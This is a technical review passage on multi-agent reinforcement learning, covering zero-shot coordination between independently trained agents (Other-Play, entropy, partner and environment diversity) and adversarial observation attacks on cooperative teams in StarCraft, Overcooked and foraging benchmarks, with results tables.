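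$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2) \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

The self-play score $\overline{SP}$ measures how well agents perform with the partners they trained with. The cross-play score $\overline{XP}$ measures how well they perform with agents from the other training runs, without further learning. The gap is $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$.

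This is the same performance gap, measured with unfamiliar partners, so the same cautions apply. A single bad run can also distort the cross-play average, because each run appears in many pairings. With eight runs, each takes part in 14 of the 56 ordered pairings. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by estimating the average from pairings in which each run appears only once.

### The lever game and Other-Play

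*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the gap with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine, so it scores 1 in self-play. A second pair does the same, but the nine levers are interchangeable, so the chance that both pairs settled on the same one is 1/9. If the pairs swap partners, their expected score is about 0.11. If everyone pulled the tenth lever, strangers would score 0.9 every time, because its unique reward lets them all identify it. Self-play avoids that lever because familiar partners can score more with any of the others.

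"Always pull the fourth lever" is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only if the partner shares it. Such a convention is possible because the game has symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged, such as swapping the names of the fourth and seventh levers. Settling on the fourth lever breaks the symmetry, as a country does by choosing to drive on the left. Teams that train separately cannot ensure that they break it the same way.

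Agents with mismatched conventions can score lower together than agents that use no convention. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three actions. If both players choose the first action, or both choose the second, they earn 2. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either player chooses the third, they earn 1. Self-play teams score 2 with their own partners but average 0 with strangers, while a team that always chose the third action would earn 1 with both.

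Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, removes the benefit of arbitrary conventions during training. With $\Phi$ as the set of known symmetries, it looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice it works as follows:

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the task. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reordering the nine 1-levers.
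2. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each agent.
3. Each agent observes and acts under its own labels, and the program translates its actions back. What one agent knows as lever four may be lever seven to the other.
4. The agents learn from the shared reward with any ordinary algorithm.

Under this objective, a policy that always pulls a particular 1-lever scores only 1/9. Pulling the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, because relabelling never swaps it with another lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other designer cannot do better with a different training method.

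The proof assumes that the two sides share no labels. People often share them, and might all choose the leftmost lever. Other-Play also needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that discovering them is computationally hard. Even a complete list may leave several equally good policies that do not work together.

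### Early results in Hanabi and Overcooked

In Hanabi, swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used colour swaps as their symmetries. They added Other-Play to SAD, a leading self-play method at the time, both with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. For each variant, they trained twelve teams, three seeds for each of four network designs. The table gives average scores out of 25.

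| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods have similar self-play scores, but plain SAD keeps only about a tenth of its score in cross-play. For example, one SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play makes codes based on particular colours useless, but agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means one specific move, and one team did. The auxiliary task raised cross-play scores by 15 points, more than Other-Play did on its own, even though it doesn't directly address symmetries, which was an early sign that other training choices matter too.

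Hu and colleagues also recruited twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. The game with the Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Players kept their points after losing the third life, so both averages would be lower under the stricter rule that such a game scores zero.

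Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested partners in Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They start from the point that in a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent was counting on the partner to play well.

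For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded about sixteen games between people and divided the recordings into two sets. From each set they trained a model that imitates human players. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unknown human in the test. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain imitation model. An agent that had trained with the first imitation model did much better with the stand-in.

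The stand-in is a weaker cook than a trained agent, so some drop was inevitable. To see how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. It scored well above the self-play agents, so the stand-in's weakness cannot explain the whole drop. The StarCraft experiments with changed opponents had no such control. The pattern was weaker in tests with real people. The agent that had learned from human data did better in most layouts, but the difference was significant in only some.

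### Newer benchmarks

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked arises because agents lead each other into situations they never saw in training. This can happen even when two agents follow the same plan, if their timing or movements differ slightly. Researchers had for years treated low cross-play scores as evidence of clashing conventions.

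A toy game separates the two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an even-numbered or odd-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Odd and even always mean the same animals, so the players need no convention. Self-play teams still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit.

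To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with varied starting states. For the second group, they let all pairs of agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started further self-play from those states. Agents from different runs never learned together. The table shows self-play and cross-play scores for the three layouts where ordinary agents had a substantial gap between the two.

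| Layout | Ordinary starts | Varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The three gaps add up to 283 points with ordinary starts and 123 with varied starts. Narrow experience therefore accounts for more than half of the total, but a sizeable gap remains in two of the layouts. The test also favors varied starts, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners. Partners from new runs might create situations that none of the saved states resemble.

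OvercookedV2 is a new version of the game in which conventions matter more. Agents see only the area around them, and in some layouts only one agent can see which recipe to cook. That agent must tell the other, and serving the wrong dish can lower the score. The next table gives self-play and cross-play scores for three of the six new layouts. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a pool of self-play agents.

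| Layout | Self-play training | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

In the first layout, an agent can give up some reward to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. Self-play teams avoid this loss by inventing signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a certain counter, but strangers misread them. The second layout has no button, so strangers must work out a code during the game from whether each delivery succeeds. None of the four methods does this well. Fictitious Co-Play has small gaps between its self-play and cross-play scores partly because its self-play scores are low, although Gessler and colleagues used a small pool of training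 partners and expect a larger one to help. In the third layout, where the choice of ingredient hints at the recipe, training from varied starts still tripled the cross-play score. Many cross-play averages are smaller than their standard deviations because some pairs cooperate well and others fail completely.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a repeatable Hanabi test with human-like partners. They first trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Networks trained only by imitation play poorly in unusual positions, so the researchers continued training with self-play, adding a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the imitation model. This produced four stand-ins for human players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

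Entrants may train on 3,079 of the recorded games. They must register an evaluation in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. The organisers keep the stand-ins on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Dizdarević and colleagues report that the challenge is very difficult for existing methods, including an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The human players behind the data all use the H-group conventions, a shared collection of strategies. A good score would therefore show that an agent can play with experienced players who share a set of conventions, but not necessarily with casual club members.

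### More randomness in training

Hu and colleagues blame arbitrary conventions, and Gessler and colleagues mostly blame narrow experience. Forkel and colleagues point to a training setting that experimenters usually keep low. They used independent PPO, in which each agent learns with its own copy of proximal policy optimisation. Its training objective includes a bonus for the entropy of the policy,

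$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. After training, the researchers made each policy greedy, so that it always takes its most probable action. This removes the randomness but keeps the preferences that the agent learned while its partner was acting partly at random.

The table gives self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. The higher coefficient is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

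| Players | $\alpha = 0.01$ | Higher $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

With two players, changing one number closes almost all of the gap and gives a slightly higher score than Off-Belief Learning, a specialised method for zero-shot coordination, which scored 24.30. Each average comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences are far larger than the standard errors.

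The game with three actions shows why randomness helps. Against a partner who chooses all three actions equally often, the first action earns $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ on average and the third earns 1. An agent whose partner stays random therefore learns to prefer the third action, which suits unfamiliar partners. Forkel and colleagues prove more generally that, above some threshold for $\alpha$, training leads from any starting point to the same policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. The proof covers policies stored as tables and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to noisy, finite steps, but the authors found a mistake and withdrew that part.

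Agents that treat symmetrical options alike can still score poorly, as in the lever game. Against a partner who pulls all ten levers equally often, a lever worth 1 earns 0.1 on average, and the lever worth 0.9 earns 0.09. Above the threshold, agents would therefore choose among the nine identical levers and match a stranger one time in nine, whereas Other-Play finds the 0.9 lever.

Forkel and colleagues give a similar example. Alice sees a pet and can give up points to show it to Bob, who earns the team 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also quit for 1 point. If showing the pet takes 3 points, high entropy leads to the best policy that works with strangers, which earns 7. If it takes 8, that policy would still earn 2, but Alice learns to quit because a partly random Bob too often fails to use the information. A similar problem occurs in Yokai, a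 newer test environment proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, where the gap closes only when $\alpha$ is so high that the agents hardly learn to play.

These results are compatible with the view that conventions cause the failures, and they suggest that whether agents form arbitrary conventions depends heavily on how they train. The explanation is less clear in Overcooked, where cross-play sometimes kept improving up to $\alpha = 0.50$. Agents that act more randomly also visit more situations, so the improvement could come from that or from forming fewer arbitrary conventions. These results do not show how a higher coefficient affects robustness to other disturbances.

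### Populations of partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many partners so that it cannot depend on the habits of one. In population-based training as Carroll and colleagues used it, the algorithm repeatedly draws pairs from a pool, trains them together, and replaces the worst agents with altered copies of the best. Their pool did no better than self-play at preparing agents for human partners in general, perhaps because agents that learn together can all adopt the same convention. Fictitious Co-Play avoids this by training the pool's members separately. It saves early, weaker versions of them as well, freezes the whole pool $P$, and then trains a new agent to maximise its average return with a randomly drawn partner:

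$$J(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\big[J(\pi_i, \pi_C)\big]$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the new agent's policy. It can learn to respond to any habit in the pool, but not necessarily to one that is missing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every self-play agent learns to cook with onions, so a pool of such agents contains none that cooks with tomatoes. When a human partner starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool spoils it.

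One remedy is to make the pool of training partners more diverse. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, train agents with deliberately different conventions. In a user study on the Coordination Ring layout, their method was the only one to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. The evidence is modest because it comes from one layout and the p-value is 0.045.

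A pool of training partners may need more than variety. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, generated the most behaviourally diverse pool they could in Overcooked. They found that a pool was more useful if it helped the agent learn to infer what its partner was doing and why.

### Many environments

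Training a population of partners takes a lot of compute, and the resulting agent has usually learned to play in only one kitchen. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the environment instead. Each agent trains only in self-play, but every episode takes place in a new kitchen from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts. A routine such as "walk to the third cell and interact" no longer works, so the agent has to learn something more general about sharing the task.

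The researchers excluded the five standard kitchen layouts from training, then compared their agents' cross-play scores on them with those of methods trained on each layout. Their agents scored higher on average, despite having seen neither the kitchen nor the partner before. On 100 other unseen kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and the strong single-layout method E3T both scored zero. Training for an extra 100 million steps on one standard layout raised cross-play scores there but lowered them in unseen kitchens.

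High cross-play scores might only mean that all runs had learned the same routine, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. They then treated the choice of method as a game and examined which methods would spread if designers gradually shifted towards those that scored better. The mix of methods moved towards training across environments, with or without the extra training steps on one layout.

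Results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played, forty on each of two layouts. Agents trained across environments scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained on those layouts. Participants still rated the agents trained across environments as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way to its partner loses points when the partner has a poor plan.

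Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both partners and environments during training in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first train a pool of self-play agents across many environments, then train a new agent with that pool across many environments. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

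One of their tests is a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. When tested with new partners and new goal positions, agents trained with varied environments alone scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied environments and varied partners. This is because practice with new positions teaches an agent to find the goals, but the pair still has to choose between two equally good ones, as in the lever game. Practice with different partners gives an agent a reason to watch where the other is heading.

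In Overcooked, the combined method had the best cross-play on both the standard and the unseen layouts. It also scored highest with 73 human participants, who played on the same two layouts as in the earlier study. But the comparison left out E3T, which had scored highest with people in that study. The pool was no more varied than others. It scored 0.30 on a measure of how much its members' action choices differ, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for the method of Sarkar and colleagues. The advantage therefore probably comes from the varied kitchens and the prediction task. Cross-play was clearly lower without the prediction task.

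None of this rules out the entropy explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their main agent with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and Forkel and colleagues note that earlier Overcooked studies, including Jha and colleagues', used at most 0.1. A direct comparison would train self-play agents with a coefficient of 0.50 on one kitchen and on many, then pair both groups with the same unfamiliar partners. If higher entropy alone closed most of the gap on the familiar kitchen, training on many kitchens would mainly help agents cope with new kitchens.

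### Are random seeds a fair test?

Nearly all cross-play scores come from one program run with different seeds, whereas two companies using the same algorithm would write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such implementation differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as the network type, number of layers, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded 11 whose self-play score was below 5, because a team that plays badly with itself reveals little about coordination.

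Among the rest, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.61–5.17 and 4.75–4.94, allow for a true difference of roughly 0.3 points, but not for a collapse like the one in Hanabi. So for this algorithm in this game, different seeds were a reasonable substitute for separate implementations. However, all the variants came from one research group, which used one reading of the algorithm and one list of symmetries. Independent engineers might also differ on those.

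Partners trained from different seeds are a much poorer substitute for people. In the Hanabi test with club members, the self-play bot averaged 9.15, compared with 20.99 when it played with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Some of that drop must come from amateurs making more mistakes than trained agents do, but mistakes cannot explain all of it, because the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 with the same people.

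## Sensor noise and falsified observations

An agent can also fail because its readings are wrong, even if the map, the opponents and the partners are all familiar. The error may come from a noisy sensor or from an attacker who falsifies what the agent sees, and it leads the agent to choose an action for a situation it is not in.

### Perturbations and budgets

Let $o_i$ be the list of numbers that agent $i$ should receive as its observation. A perturbation $\delta_i$ changes this list to

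$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.1, every number can move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The agent picks its action from $\tilde{o}_i$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state. Budgets from different environments are comparable only if the observations use the same units. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale for a health reading between 0 and 1, but only ten centimetres for a position in metres. Experimenters often also cut falsified numbers back to the valid range, which makes the attacker weaker than the budget alone implies, as *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) points out.

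Random noise comes from a fixed distribution and does not depend on what the agent will do. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, draws it uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ as a baseline for stronger attacks.

Gradient-based noise exploits the agent's own network. If $a^*$ is the action that the agent prefers given its true observation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes this action least likely. It calculates how the probability $\pi_i(a^* \mid o_i + \delta_i)$ responds to each number and moves every number a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction:

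$$\delta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta_i}\,\pi_i(a^* \mid o_i + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon$ keeps the change within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the step once, and projected gradient descent repeats it several times.

A learned adversary is a separate agent trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the team's reward as its own. Gradient-based noise makes an agent abandon its preferred action, which may or may not hurt the team. A learned adversary can find out which wrong action hurts the team most, even when the harm appears only later in the episode.

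Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that an adversary with a fixed policy turns the problem into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Such an adversary is equivalent to an unreliable sensor, so the observation function $O$ can describe it. $O$ cannot describe an adversary that always picks the worst perturbation for the team's current policy, because it would then have to change whenever the team changed its policy.

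### How a small error splits a team

In StarCraft battles, agents often concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy. Suppose two agents face enemy A with health 0.40 and enemy B with health 0.45, and each agent shoots whichever looks weaker. An attacker adds 0.03 to one agent's reading of A and subtracts 0.03 from its reading of B. That agent now sees A at 0.43 and B at 0.42 and shoots B, while its partner sees the true values and shoots A. Two opposite shifts of size $\epsilon$ reverse the order whenever the true difference is less than $2\epsilon$.

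Suppose each shot removes 0.10 of health. We can then estimate the attack's effect by counting the rounds in which each enemy can fire back. If both agents shoot A first, A survives for two rounds and B for five, which makes seven in total. If the attacker deceives one agent so that they split their fire, A survives for four rounds and B for five, which makes nine. The same shifts keep working because both enemies lose health at the same rate, so the difference in their health stays at 0.05. If the attacker deceived both agents in the same way, they would destroy B first and then A, for a total of eight. Deceiving one agent therefore does more damage here than deceiving both. A lone agent that chose the wrong target would face fourteen rounds of fire instead of thirteen.

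Random noise with the same budget is much less dangerous in this example. If each reading has an independent error between −0.03 and 0.03, an agent picks the wrong target about 1.4% of the time. If each error is exactly 0.03 in a random direction, the figure rises to 25%. A comparison between random and worst-case noise therefore depends on how much of the budget the random noise uses.

Independent errors can still have connected effects. Mingqian Li (2027), in *SIGMA*, compares each agent's decision outputs, such as its action values, with and without noise along the same trajectory. Li hypothesizes that the changes in these outputs rise and fall together among agents whose tasks depend on one another, and that some agents are far more sensitive than others. In the example, the changes could rise together because both agents are easy to mislead when the enemies' health is nearly equal, even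 though their errors are unrelated.

### Attacks on one or two agents

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate an observation attack on a cooperative team. They attacked a QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots in SMAC, altering only one Stalker's observations. A learned adversary chooses a wrong action for the Stalker, and a second procedure then computes a false observation that leads the Stalker to take it. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero.

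Some of the changes may have been large. Lin and colleagues report that the changes summed to 8.3 across 96 numbers. That total could come from changing every number by about 0.09 or from changing about eight of them by a full unit. A limit on the largest single change could allow the first case and rule out the second.

In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) let the victim change at every time step. Their method, RTCA, looks for critical agents, meaning those whose actions matter most to the team at that moment:

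1. The attacker trains a network to estimate the team's return from the state and the joint action. It includes exploratory actions in the data, because a network trained only on good play would misjudge bad moves.
2. At each time step, an evolutionary search starts from 400 candidates. Each candidate names the victims and a wrong action for each of them. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest estimated return.
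3. One gradient step on each victim's network produces a false observation that favours the chosen action.

Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with random noise, FGSM and two learned adversaries, ATLA and PAAD. ATLA outputs the false observations directly, whereas PAAD first chooses harmful actions and then computes observations that induce them. The budget was 0.1, and every method except RTCA attacked randomly chosen agents. The table gives the win rates of QMIX teams in per cent, first with one victim and then with two.

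| Team | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | ATLA | PAAD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97 | 100 / 90 | 90 / 42 | 97 / 100 | 77 / 52 | 84 / 29 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97 | 100 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 97 / 93 | 87 / 10 | 52 / 10 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90 | 94 / 94 | 65 / 13 | 84 / 81 | 65 / 10 | 32 / 0 |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90 | 90 / 90 | 61 / 6 | 94 / 74 | 48 / 16 | 35 / 6 |

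Random noise had almost no effect on these teams. ATLA did little more damage, probably because it has to choose every number in every false observation at once. Choosing the victim carefully helped the attacker most when it could deceive only one agent. With two victims, FGSM did nearly as much damage as RTCA in the three mixed teams, although it doesn't use the team's return. Each figure comes from only 32 battles, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The larger differences are still convincing, but the exact ranking of the attacks is uncertain.

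Random noise can also substantially reduce performance. Han and colleagues disturbed the readings of every agent in a task where three agents must cover a set of landmarks. MAPPO earned an average return of −382 without noise, −524 with random noise and −572 with a learned adversary, even though the disturbed teams had trained under the same kind of disturbance. Random noise thus lowered the return by about three quarters as much as the adversary did. In that task, an agent's position matters continuously and every agent receives noise, whereas in the StarCraft test only one or two agents received noise and the others could compensate.

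### Attackers with less knowledge

FGSM and RTCA need the weights of the victims' networks, which an outsider rarely has. An attacker without them can try to train a substitute network to copy the team's behaviour. The copy often has similar weaknesses, so a false observation that causes errors in the copy may also cause them in the original.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, an attack that trains a copy of each agent from pairs of observations and actions. At each time step, a learned policy selects one victim and one harmful action, and the attack uses the copy's gradients to construct the false observation. Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with Lin's attack on a fixed victim and with random noise on all agents. The table gives the win rate in per cent for QMIX teams in SMAC, followed by the largest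 change to any number in the observations.

| Team | AdapAM | Fixed victim | Random noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mixed units | 0 / 0.14 | 25 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.35 |
| 8 Marines | 0 / 0.12 | 32 / 0.15 | 6 / 0.33 |
| 24 Zerglings and Banelings | 22 / 0.16 | 43 / 0.22 | 16 / 0.37 |
| 27 Marines | 28 / 0.19 | 47 / 0.23 | 23 / 0.39 |

Without an attack, all four teams won at least 94% of battles. Moving between victims did more damage with smaller changes than staying with one. The noise was two to three times as large as AdapAM's perturbations and affected every agent at once, which may explain why the noise column seems to contradict Zhou and Liu's results. In the two larger teams, the noise did more damage than AdapAM.

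An existing detector that looks for unusual actions also had more difficulty spotting AdapAM than noise on all agents. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect detection, was 0.57 and 0.59 against AdapAM for the two smaller teams and 0.39 and 0.36 for the larger ones. Against noise on all agents, it was between 0.82 and 0.91. When only one of twenty-seven agents is attacked, there are few unusual actions to detect.

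Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but their attacker can control the victims' actions while it prepares the attack, and its selection policy takes the full state of the environment as input. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) needs less preparation. It learns from recordings of the task, which may come from a different controller, and never queries the victim, though it does read the current observation at every step. The work concerns single agents, so it provides little evidence about teams.

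### Attacks that do not model the policy

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attack that doesn't use a model of the agents' policy. They reason that agents can coordinate only if they perceive the situation in compatible ways, so an attacker can disrupt a team by making its members' observations disagree, without knowing how any agent would respond.

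Their Misalign attack applies when the attacker can read and change the observations but cannot see actions or rewards. It first trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the others, $o_{-i}$, by minimising the average error

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\|f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i\big\|_2^2$$

When agents perceive the same situation, their observations tend to be correlated and the error is small. The attack uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbations within the budget that maximize the error. Andam and colleagues trained the network on observations from 5,000 time steps and found that 1,000 could be enough.

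A large prediction error does not guarantee a bad decision. In the example with two enemies, the attacker could raise both of one agent's readings by 0.03 and lower both of the other agent's. The agents would then disagree about each enemy's health, but both would still shoot A.

The Hadamard attack applies when the attacker can change observations without reading them. It shifts numbers in each agent's observation up or down by $\epsilon$, following a different row of a Hadamard matrix for each agent. The matrix contains only 1s and −1s, and its rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two rows' corresponding entries add up to zero. Andam and colleagues chose orthogonal patterns over opposite ones because three or more agents cannot all have patterns opposite to one another. Their construction needs patterns whose length is a power of two, so any remaining numbers in the observation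 stay unchanged. In the smallest foraging tasks, the attack alters only eight of the 15 numbers in each observation.

For two agents and two readings, the patterns are $(+\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ and $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. In the example, the agent with the first pattern still shoots A and the agent with the second switches to B, so the team splits. If the observation listed B before A, neither agent would change its choice. When both orders are equally likely, the attack splits the team 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% for random shifts of the same size.

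Andam and colleagues tested their attacks on 22 tasks: ten in Level-Based Foraging, six in Multi-Robot Warehouse and six in StarCraft. They compared these attacks with a gradient attack that has full access to the policy, an imitation attack and the most damaging of several kinds of random noise.

- In foraging, at least one of the two new attacks matched or beat imitation in six of the ten tasks. Returns fell fastest where all agents had to collect the food together.
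- In the warehouse, both attacks came close to imitation in all but one task, and Hadamard consistently did more damage than random noise.
- In StarCraft, Misalign outperformed imitation at many budgets in five of the six battles and came very close to the full-access attack in two. Hadamard was barely better than random noise in three.

The imitation attack also had data from only 5,000 time steps, and might have done better with more. Even so, the comparison shows that an attacker with little data can do substantial damage without seeing any actions. Misalign was less effective where the agents' observations overlapped little, because $f_\theta$ had few correlations to learn.

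These attacks are usually weaker when they target only some of the agents. Misalign remained effective when it targeted at least half the team, and it weakened less than Hadamard did when there were fewer victims. It selects the agents whose observations the network predicts best, on the assumption that they see what most of the team sees. Choosing victims this way for Hadamard shifts, rather than at random, increased the loss of return by an average of 11.5 percentage points in foraging and about six in each of the other two environments. The largest increase was 58 points, in a foraging task with two victims out of three agents. With one victim in the same task, the increase was never more than four points.

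A team may also finish its task late. In one foraging task on an eight-by-eight grid, Misalign lengthened episodes by 6% at a budget of 0.1, 52% at 0.2 and 286% at 0.75. The last increase, the largest in the study, made episodes almost four times as long. Across the ten foraging tasks, the change in episode length at a budget of 0.1 ranged from a 6% decrease to a 34% increase. In three tasks, the increase was the same at budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, which suggests that episodes were reaching a time limit. If so, the team was not finishing the task, and the figures understate the delay.

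### When every agent's view may be false

Falsified observations also make it harder to define the best policy. Han and colleagues model each agent as having its own adversary, which knows the true state $s$ and can show the agent any state from a permitted set around $s$. For a joint policy $\pi$, let $\bar{V}_\pi(s)$ be the team's expected return from state $s$ when the adversaries act to minimize that return. Han and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves the highest possible $\bar{V}_\pi(s)$ in every state at once, which would be a natural goal, does not always exist.

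When adversaries can falsify observations, a team may have no policy that guarantees the best reward in every state. Suppose a team earns 1 in state $s_1$ if everyone turns left, 1 in state $s_2$ if everyone turns right, and 0 otherwise, and the adversaries can make either state look like the other. Always turning left guarantees 1 in $s_1$ but earns 0 in $s_2$, and always turning right does the reverse. No policy can guarantee 1 in both states, because the adversaries can show the agents the same observations in both.

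Even a Nash equilibrium may not exist. In such an equilibrium, no agent could raise the return in any state by changing its own policy alone, and no adversary could lower it by changing its own. Han and colleagues give a counterexample. Each state has an equilibrium when considered separately, but the equilibria for different states may require different actions in response to the same reading. An earlier study proved that an equilibrium exists if the adversaries replace each true state with a distinct false one. The readings would then still carry all the information, and agents could in principle learn to decode them.

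Han and colleagues therefore optimise the worst-case return averaged over start states:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\bar{V}_\pi(s_0)\big]$$

A policy with the highest value provably exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the small team starts in $s_1$ 70% of the time, its best policy is to always turn left, which has a value of 0.7.

This approach solves the mathematical problem by accepting losses in some states. It weights each start state by how often that state occurs, so a rare but dangerous one has little influence on the chosen policy unless the designer gives it more weight. In the model, agents respond only to their current reading. Agents with memory might notice an implausible jump in an enemy's reported health, which would give them some protection that the model leaves out.

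### Can an attacker write to the sensors?

All of these attacks require the ability to change what an agent observes. Andam and colleagues say that they study how to use this ability, not how to obtain it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues object that an attacker usually cannot modify another agent's observations directly. They instead left the observations unaltered and trained opponents, in simulated contests between humanoid robots, to move in ways that confused their victims.

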